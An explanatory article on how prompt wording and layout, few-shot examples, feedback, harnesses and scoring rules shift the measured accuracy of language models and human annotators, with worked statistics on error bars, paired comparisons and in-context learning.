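# How prompts, examples and light feedback change the measured ability of models and people

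## What is measured and what can change it

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Researchers measure how well a model does a task by giving it a test, a set of items with known answers, and reporting its accuracy, the share of items it got right. People take the same tests. Annotators, who label texts or images for research and industry, are also scored against known answers, and their scores are often the standard for judging a model's.

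An accuracy figure depends partly on the test as well as on the model or person who took it. The score can change with the wording of the question, whether solved examples came with it, whether anyone pointed out earlier mistakes, and how half-right answers were marked, even if the model or person is otherwise the same.

### One message, four conditions

In an invented example, a city transport office wants to sort its mail into complaints, questions and everything else. One message reads: "The lift at Mill Street has been out since Monday. When will it be back?" The office counts any report of a fault as a complaint, even a polite one that ends in a question mark, so the correct label is "complaint". Someone who doesn't know that convention could sensibly answer "question".

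In the barest version of the test, the model receives this:

> Label the message as complaint, question or other. Answer with one word.
>
> The lift at Mill Street has been out since Monday. When will it be back? →

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. This prompt contains instructions and the item but no solved examples, so the test is zero-shot. The office could have worded the request differently or listed the three labels in another order. Each version is a formulation of the question, and accuracy can differ between formulations, sometimes by a lot.

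For the second condition the office puts three solved examples between the instructions and the item:

> The ticket machine at Harbour Road kept my card. Who do I call? → complaint
>
> Do dogs need a ticket on the 14? → question
>
> Thank you to the driver who waited for my mother. → other

The test is now few-shot. The first example shows the convention about faults, which was not in the instructions. The vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fit in the text GPT-3 could take in at once. They also tested the model with a single example, which they called one-shot.

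In the third condition, the prompt opens with a record of the model's earlier errors. One entry might show that the model labelled "No heating on the 7:40 again, is this normal?" as a question, and that the correct label is "complaint" because the message reports a fault. This is light feedback, meaning a small amount of information about earlier answers, given without retraining the model.

In the fourth condition, the model gets a second attempt. If it answers "question" to the message about the lift, the testing software adds "incorrect" to the text and the model answers again. This is also light feedback, but it is about an item that counts towards the score, which makes the result harder to interpret. With three labels, blind guessing is right 33% of the time on the first attempt and, because "incorrect" rules out one label, 67% of the time by the second. If the office used only two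 labels, the second attempt would test nothing, because anyone who switched answers would be right. A score from second attempts therefore has to be reported alongside the score that guessing would get under the same rule.

A human annotator can do the job under the same four conditions. In the first, she gets a sheet with the instructions and the message. In the second, the sheet also has the three sorted messages below the instructions. For the error record, the office mixes gold questions, which have known answers, into her work and later shows her the ones she got wrong with the correct labels. For the second attempt, her screen shows "incorrect" and lets her choose again.

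Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot, or sometimes zero-shot, testing gives the fairest comparison between a model and people. They observed that people who set tasks for online crowd workers commonly include one demonstration. They also warned that a task can be unfairly hard when it comes with instructions alone. They gave the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200m dash, where even a person would have to guess what the table should contain.

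Solved examples and error records do not change a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set by training that its behaviour depends on. Brown and colleagues made this part of their definition of few-shot testing and contrasted it with fine-tuning, which does change the weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples or more. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a deployed model's parameters do not change while it generates text, and that most designs have no editable long-term memory. So if the office deletes the three examples from the prompt, the model loses their help, whereas the annotator may remember the point about faults for weeks.

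People usually call the effect of the examples in-context learning, but they disagree about how much learning it involves. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an efficient way to activate knowledge the model acquired in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has seen before.

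### What goes into a score

A scoring rule is the procedure that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Suppose the model replies "Complaint, though it is also a question". A strict rule that accepts only the single word "complaint" fails this reply. A looser rule that searches for the right label anywhere in the text passes it, but would also pass a reply that listed all three labels. Simple matching doesn't work for longer answers, so evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference answer, although judge models also make mistakes.

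The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and collects the answers. For the transport office, this could be a twenty-line script. For an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, the harness also controls which tools are available, what happens after an error and when to stop. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. One of their examples is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

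That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The harness mainly changed how many tokens (word fragments) the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

All this fits in one line:

observed score = f(system, items, way of giving the test, scoring rule) + chance

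The system is the model or the person. The way of giving the test covers the prompt, the examples, the feedback, the number of attempts and the harness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a statistical version, in which a single result is the sum of an overall average, separate contributions from the item, the prompt wording, the model and the randomness setting, and terms for pairs of these acting together. The pair terms allow for a wording that helps one model and does nothing for another, or that helps on some items and hurts on others.

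Scores can be used to compare two systems only if the items, test procedure and scoring rule match, or if someone has measured the effect of the mismatch. Suppose the model scores 84% with the three solved examples and the annotators score 80% with the instructions alone. The four-point difference may come from the examples. Even if we knew that the examples add four points to the model's score, we wouldn't know how the two compare when both get the examples, because they could add more or fewer points to the annotators' score.

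How strictly conditions should be matched depends on the question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same in every comparison. If the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, however, evaluators may tune the prompt to each model, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do. They must tune it on different items from those used for the final score. Such a comparison should arguably match the effort that went into each prompt, which few people record.

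Human scores need the same care. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a test, used as a reference for models. The group must be stated because the score can depend on it. In *RAFT* (2021), a collection of real-world text-classification tasks, the human answer to each item was the most common label among five crowd workers. That baseline beat GPT-3 on 8 of 11 tasks, but one worker alone could score quite differently from a five-person vote.

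### How large a difference chance can produce

Match everything and scores will still wobble. The office's 500 test messages are a sample of all the messages it could have used, and another 500 would have given a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

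SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of items. At 80% accuracy on 500 items this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Precision improves slowly, because n sits under a square root. With 100 items the standard error at the same accuracy is 4 points, and getting it down to 1 point takes 1,600 items.

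Many published comparisons omit this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (standard test sets). Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a report that the US standards institute released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The formula above is meant to give an interval for the wider population. If the office cared only about these 500 messages, the interval would not need to account for chance in which messages it picked.

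Some randomness would remain even then, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and uses data noise for the randomness that comes from sampling the questions. Averaging several runs on each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang notes that this is hardly possible with people, who cannot completely forget what they thought the first time. Testing whether an annotator has improved after seeing a correction therefore requires new items.

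Now suppose the office tries two prompts. Prompt A gets 80% and prompt B gets 83%. If each ran on its own set of 500 messages, the standard errors combine, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4.8 points either way, and a gain of 3 points could easily be luck. If both ran on the same 500 messages, the office can go through them item by item, and the answer depends on how many items changed hands:

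| Same 80% and 83% | Only B right | Only A right | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of messages | unknown | unknown | −1.8 to +7.8 points |
| Same messages, few changes | 25 | 10 | +0.7 to +5.3 points |
| Same messages, many changes | 70 | 55 | −1.4 to +7.4 points |

In the middle row, B corrected 25 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, which is decent evidence that B is better. In the last row, it corrected 70 and spoiled 55. The net gain is again 15, but it is weak evidence because so many answers changed in both directions. The two percentages do not distinguish these cases, so a study that reports only averages omits information its readers need.

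Paired comparison, which compares results item by item, works because hard items tend to be hard under both prompts, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared difficulty. Wang compares this to two students' marks of 50% and 60%, which mean more if both sat the same exam than if one sat last year's, which may have been easier. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest difference that would count as significant between two typical models at about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

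The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue of tests. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. When Miller recalculated its standard error with the questions grouped by passage, the result was three times as large. Reworded questions raise the same problem. Fifty messages, each worded ten ways, produce 500 answers but far fewer than 500 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the error from resampled whole questions, each kept together with all its paraphrases.

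Extra items also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt or judge. If the office tests one wording with one judge model, ten thousand messages will give a very precise accuracy for that pair, but another pair might give a different figure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about judge models, whose disagreements add an error that collecting more items doesn't reduce. In tests on safety ratings and political labelling, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for such choices in the testing set-up. An interval of plus or minus 3.5 points is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty for an 80% score on 500 independent items, if the claim is meant to apply beyond the one prompt and judge tested.

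## Rewording the prompt and scoring the answer

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much the accuracy of dozens of language models changes when the same question is worded differently. They disagree about the cause. Some think the models change their answers, while others think the models mostly give the same answers in different words that the scoring rule fails to match.

### Making equivalent prompts

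The transport office's prompt has a fixed part, which asks for a label, and a slot for the message. Researchers call a text with slots a template. They vary the fixed part and keep the items the same.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rephrase each task's original instruction, or to describe the task and then write instructions from the description. This produced an average of more than 200 prompt templates per task across 25 tasks. A member of the team read them all and discarded those that no longer meant the same thing. These made up 10% of the templates for LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and about 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. Whether two prompts are equivalent is therefore a person's judgement, although a second reader who checked 375 of the templates mostly agreed.

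Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words alone and changed only the layout. They wrote a small grammar that builds a layout from parts. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A space, a line break or some other mark joins the fields, and answer options carry letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The grammar can put a descriptor in capitals but can't replace it with a synonym. For the office, these two layouts would count as equivalent:

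> Message: Do dogs need a ticket on the 14?
> Label:

> MESSAGE - Do dogs need a ticket on the 14? || LABEL -

The grammar excludes combinations that people are unlikely to write. Sclar and colleagues also kept the solved examples and their order constant, because the examples, and even the separators between them, also affect the score.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes, with seven kinds that include spelling mistakes, near-synonyms, new labels for the answer options and a new order of the options.

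### Three measures of the effect

Suppose a model scores 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 61% on five wordings of the office's prompt. The spread is the best score minus the worst, here 23 points. The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, here 8.2 points. Without the fifth wording, the spread would be 6 points and the standard deviation 2.2, so one bad wording can account for most of either figure.

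The spread between the best and worst formulations can grow but never shrink as researchers try more of them. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Some of the spread is also due to chance. If ten layouts were equally good and the model's answers varied at random from one to the next, the best and worst would still differ by up to about 5 points on average over 1,000 items. A spread of 20 points in one study can describe the same behaviour as a standard deviation of 6 in another, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

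Rank correlation is about comparing models. Take K models, rank them by accuracy under one prompt and again under another, and let d be the change in a model's rank. Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( K(K² − 1) )

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two prompts rank the models in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Researchers average ρ over all pairs of prompts.

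Mizrahi and colleagues used a related measure, Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between templates to 1 for the same ranking under all of them. With many templates, W is almost equal to the average ρ, so their values are comparable to those of later studies that report ρ.

### What the first studies found

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in most of the prompts. Over ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, about a tenth of the well-known maximum of 76, which came from Llama-2-13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. In a wider search over 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Llama-2-70B, the largest model in its family, had a median of 17 in the same search.

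Tiny edits can produce such numbers. On a task with four possible categories, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Sclar and colleagues changed one feature of a layout, then a second, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily over the three versions. It did so about a third of the time, which is what three numbers in random order would give. A developer who adjusts a layout one step at a time therefore has little basis for predicting whether the next change will help.

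A layout that suited one model often didn't help another, so the choice of layout can change which model scores higher. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put the lower-scoring model ahead by at least 2 points. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings changed more when the wording of the prompt changed too. They tested 16 open models, none larger than 15 billion parameters, and a few older OpenAI models. Agreement between rankings (W) was 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY puzzles and 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Even on BIG-bench Hard, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first of 11 under one template and ninth under another. Those two templates disagreed the most of more than ten thousand possible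 pairs, and each score was based on only 100 items, so chance could have added a lot to the difference. The low W values on LMENTRY are better evidence because they summarise all the templates.

Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

In one LMENTRY task in this study, the model has to pick which of two words rhymes with a third. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% when the prompt had a comma before the two choices and 85% when it had a colon. Blind guessing would get about 50%, so not knowing the answer can't explain the 8%. The model could have reliably picked the wrong word, but it seems more likely that most of its replies came in a form that the scoring script didn't accept.

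### How a correct answer comes to count as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that two common kinds of automatic scoring cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording.

In log-likelihood scoring, which is usual for multiple-choice tests, the model never writes an answer. The harness takes each permitted answer a, such as the letter "B", and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the prompt:

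score(a) = Σ log p( next piece of a | prompt and earlier pieces of a )

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Suppose the office uses the letters A for complaint, B for question and C for other. The message is a question about whether dogs need a ticket, so the correct letter is B. The template ends with the request "State your choice as: I have chosen option [letter]". A model that follows this will begin with "I", and might give that word a probability of 98%. The harness compares only the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first word, which might be 0.9%, 0.4% and 0.1%. "A" is the highest of the three, perhaps because so many English sentences start with that word, so the harness records "complaint" and marks it wrong. If the model had been allowed to write its answer, it would have written "I have chosen option B". With a template that ends in "Answer:",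 the same model might give "B" a probability of 90% and be marked correct.

If this happened on every item, the harness would record the same letter almost every time, and accuracy on a four-option test would be about 25%. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by log-likelihood on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, its accuracy ranged from 25% under one template to 90% under another. The 25% result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

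In answer extraction, the model writes a reply and a fixed rule determines its score. Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by prefix matching, which checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the expected answer is "B", the reply "The answer is B" fails. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual rule counts shared words. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years", only one of the two words in each answer matches, so a fully correct reply scores 0.5.

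In 2023, Sclar and colleagues made small single changes to prompt layouts and scored the results under both kinds of rule. With prefix matching, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when the answers were ranked by probability. The choice of rule more than doubled the apparent number of sensitive cases. The medians for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B are also hard to compare, because the first comes from prefix matching and the second from probability ranking.

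### Rescoring with a judge model

To test their objection, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, which removes the randomness of repeated runs. Where a task had a conventional scoring rule, the researchers scored the answers with it and then again with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

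On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The correlation between templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so two templates' rankings typically differed by less than one swap of adjacent models. Average accuracy also rose, as expected if the old scoring rule had been rejecting correct answers.

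Three students then checked the judge. For each benchmark, they read one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, 3,600 answers in total. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92. Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students agreed with each other no better on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
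|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations for MATH cover all seven models, while those in the other rows cover only the four open ones. The conventional scoring rule for MATH simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equal. Rankings under this rule were as steady as under the judge model, so a careful scoring rule can also produce steady rankings.

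Hua and colleagues also tested two models from 2023, to see whether newer models had become more robust. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. So the older generation also looks far steadier under better scoring. This doesn't quite settle how to explain the results of Sclar and colleagues, because Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those outputs. The earlier study also used prompts with solved examples, which show the model what form an answer should take, and it varied punctuation rather than whole instructions.

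A judge can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its standard deviation over the templates was 2.0 points. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

### What better scoring leaves behind

The last column of the table weakens the objection. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the students gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. For nearly half, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though only human readers scored the answers. The 52% figure is rough because it comes from 50 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 38% to 66%.

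A low standard deviation can coexist with this because, as with the office's two prompts, gains and losses on single questions can cancel out in the average. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, had pressed this point a year earlier and proposed a measure for single questions. Take all pairs of templates and count the share in which one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs, so a question that the model gets right under k of them has

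S = k(12 − k) / 66

This is 0 when all templates agree and peaks at 0.55 when they split six to six. The average over all questions is the chance that two templates picked at random disagree about a question. Zhuo and colleagues regard anything below 0.1 as robust. (The fraction k/12 is itself an estimate of what some researchers call accessibility, the probability of a correct answer over equivalent formulations.)

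From the students' verdicts, we can roughly estimate how often two templates produce different verdicts on the same GPQA Diamond question. The rate is lowest if only one of the 12 templates differed from the rest on each of the 48% of questions with mixed results. In that case, 11 of the 66 pairs of templates differ on each of those questions, which gives an average of 0.08 across the whole test. For the upper limit, we can use the Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 that Hua and colleagues report for agreement between templates. Kappa is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance can't exceed 0.5, so the observed disagreement is at most 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.16. Two reasonable wordings of the test would therefore produce different verdicts on between about one question in twelve and one in six. Hua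 and colleagues interpret the same results as showing that templates hardly matter. That is fair for average accuracy, but it poorly describes what happens to someone who asks one hard question once.

Rankings on GPQA Diamond were also unstable. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 across all seven models but only 0.50 across the four open ones. The three proprietary models raise the correlation because they are clearly stronger, so any sensible test ranks them first. Models of similar strength are harder to order, and those are the ones people need the test for when they choose a model or compile a leaderboard.

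Zhuo and colleagues also found that the more probability a model put on the correct answer, the less a change of prompt affected it. This may explain the difference between ARC-Challenge and GPQA Diamond. Rewording would matter mostly for questions where a model puts only moderate probability on the correct answer, and a hard test has more of those. They found sensitivity on the competition problems of MATH too, where they used Llama-3-70B to pick out the final answers so that extraction errors wouldn't distort the result. Qwen1.5-14B was steady on common-sense questions but was the most sensitive of their eight models on MATH.

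Changing the prompt affects a model's answers to opinion questions more than its answers to factual ones, because opinion questions have no correct answer. Kamal and colleagues compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about politics and values, on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency, the share of a question's variants that produced the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. Using synonyms barely affected either type (0.938 for factual questions and 0.933 for opinions), but when the layout changed, consistency was clearly lower for opinions (0.743) than for factual questions (0.873).

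Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, with a consistency of 0.485 for factual questions and 0.328 for opinions. These two figures need some caution, because a model that keeps choosing the same answer must change its letter whenever that answer moves, and the software has to match each letter to the text it stood for. A matching error would make a consistent model look inconsistent, and 0.485 is surprisingly low for factual questions. But the gap between the two types doesn't depend on option order, since consistency over the other six kinds of change averages 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions.

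If a model surveyed on its political views agrees with a statement in one prompt layout and disagrees with it in another, neither reply is a good measure of its opinion. A judge model can't help because it has no reference answer to compare the replies with.

### When the form of the answer is part of the task

A reply in the wrong form, which has so far looked like an accident of scoring, is a real failure when software has to read the reply. If the office's sorting program expects a single word and receives a paragraph, the message won't be sorted correctly, even if the paragraph is sound.

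Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions from seven benchmarks into five wrappers, templates that each demand a different output format: a bare answer, named fields, fields between special markers, reasoning followed by an answer, or JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. For each model, he measured the spread across wrappers in accuracy, which he calls the Format Sensitivity Index, and in parseability, the share of replies from which his software could extract any answer.

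| Model | Average spread in accuracy | Average spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 points | 0.3 points |

Results for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, help explain the first row. When the wrapper specified JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the punctuation that marks a block of code on a web page. The software could read only 2.8% of the replies and counted 0.7% as correct. A programmer could probably have recovered many of the rest with a line or two of code, so the score has little to do with Phi-4's ability to answer the questions.

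Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, parseability and accuracy correlated at 0.83, and Mehta concludes that failure to follow the format explains much of the variation. This is plausible, but the correlation is partly a result of the scoring, because a reply that can't be parsed counts as wrong and accuracy therefore can't exceed parseability. Someone would have to read the unparsed replies to find out how many contained correct answers. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, so when a wrapper asked for reasoning first, some replies may have ended before they reached the answer.

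Better scoring can't recover an answer from every malformed reply. If a model copied the template and wrote "I have chosen option [letter]" without filling in the letter, no human, judge model or text pattern could extract an answer. The model would lose the point because of the prompt rather than the scoring.

Fixing the format of a model's answers can also look like a gain in ability. Polar adds a small network that picks, for each question, a plan for skipping or repeating some of a model's layers, the successive processing steps inside it. Its developers reported higher accuracy. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They found that, in the original set-up, the added network's gain came only from repairing the format of the answers, and that one fixed plan for all questions did better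 than the network. When the prompt already secured the format, the network's first choice on every model was to run the layers in their ordinary order. A fair test of a new method therefore needs a baseline whose answers the scorer can read.

### Newer models and training for robustness

Larger and more recent models may be less sensitive, but the evidence conflicts. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models with a measure that looks beneath the final answer. They start from the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer,

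v = log( p / (1 − p) )

and split v into contributions from single words and from groups of words that act together. Then they change the template slightly and record how far the contributions shift. By this measure larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions less than those without such training. Solved examples in the prompt helped too.

Even when the final answer stayed the same, most of the strong contributions changed sign or changed greatly in size. It's unclear how much this matters, since a shift that doesn't change the answer doesn't lower the score. The measure also shares a weakness with log-likelihood scoring. Because p is the probability of one particular answer token, a template that makes a different opening word more likely can lower p without changing the model's eventual answer.

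Other results on size are less encouraging. Zhuo and colleagues found about the same sensitivity in Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In Mehta's study, the largest of the four models was by far the steadiest, but each model came from a different family, so they differed in more than size.

The most recent proprietary models in these studies are GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, fast and fairly cheap models from early 2025. On ARC-Challenge, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both scored about 96% with a standard deviation of half a point or less. That small spread is reassuring, but a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers that rewording is likely to change. These results can't replace measurements on today's strongest systems. If the link with confidence holds for those systems, rewording should matter little on tests they have mastered and more on problems at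 the edge of their ability, where people most want to compare them.

Developers could also try to remove the sensitivity through training, most obviously by showing the model several phrasings of each instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared several variants of this idea on four models from two families. Training on varied phrasings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. Two more elaborate methods, which penalise a model when its outputs or internal states differ between phrasings, didn't reliably do so either. Their benefits didn't carry over from the training data to new test data.

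Sadrieh attributes part of the difficulty to how training combines the phrasings. For each phrasing, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the model's error. In 57% of the weights, the changes for at least two phrasings were in opposite directions. Averaging them, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of the total change. His method Prompt-TIES discards the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. A second method, Prompt-DARE, instead discards changes at random and enlarges the remaining ones to compensate.

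In models where training adjusted all the weights, these two methods nearly halved the variance of the results on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical swing from one phrasing to another shrank by a little under 30%.

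## Putting solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples can raise a model's score just by showing it the expected answer format. They can also supply a rule that was absent from its training data, so a gain from few-shot testing can have several causes.

### What examples convey

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of information in a set of solved examples. The transport office's three examples contain all four: the permitted answers (complaint, question, other), the form of a reply (one word after an arrow), the kind of input to expect (short messages from passengers) and part of the rule that links a message to its label (the convention about faults).

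A model can use that last kind of information in two ways. If it has seen plenty of complaint sorting in its training text, it uses the message about the ticket machine only to identify which familiar task the office means. But if the office used "complaint" for anything about buses and "question" for anything about trams, the model would have to work out the rule from the examples alone. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first ability "task recognition" and the second "task learning".

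They separated task recognition from task learning in classification experiments with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but neither larger models nor more examples improved it further. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse use of examples.

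### Working out which task is meant

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical account of task recognition. Documents tend to follow a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, often goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt that lists famous people and their nationalities. Its prediction is then an average over all the concepts that might be behind the prompt:

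p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the weight of each concept, which each new example updates by Bayes' rule. If an example is four times as probable under one concept as under another, the odds of the first concept relative to the second quadruple.

Suppose the office's task has only two possible readings: the right one, in which any reported fault is a complaint, and the wrong one, in which anything that ends in a question mark is a question. The readings start out equally likely, and each example favours the right one 4 to 1. The model gets 90% of messages right under the right reading and 50% under the wrong one. If P is the probability of the right reading, expected accuracy is 0.9P + 0.5(1 − P).

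| Examples | Odds for the right reading | P | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98% | 89% |

Accuracy rises by 19 points, but the model is no more skilled than before under either interpretation. Most of the gain comes from the first example.

The office's actual examples would do worse than this. Only the message about the ticket machine separates the two readings, because the message about dogs is a question under both and the thank-you note is "other" under both. If the ticket machine message favors one reading by 4 to 1 and the other two messages favor neither, expected accuracy with all three is 82%. Two more messages like the one about the ticket machine would have helped more than ten like the one about dogs.

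The table assumes that the model samples each answer with the probability given by the mixture formula. A model that always chose the more likely reading would reach 90% after one example. Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly and that the concept behind the prompt appears in that text. Real models match that distribution only roughly, and the second condition is hard to check.

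A list of solved examples also differs from ordinary text. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", as it might be in a list of people and their nationalities. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's accuracy still approaches the best possible as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. Longer examples help because their inputs carry evidence too.

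To test the theory, they generated artificial training text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the prompts came from concepts missing from the training text, the examples didn't help. This fits the idea that models use examples to recognize concepts they learned in training, but it doesn't explain why larger models seem able to pick up some new rules. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to large models in practical use.

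### Order and bias

The order of the examples can make a large difference in practice. Even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained varied by 10 to 40 points over the 24 possible orders of four examples. In the simple version of the theory, order makes no difference, because multiplying odds gives the same result in any order.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it whether further reviews were positive or negative. Reordering the same four reviews raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

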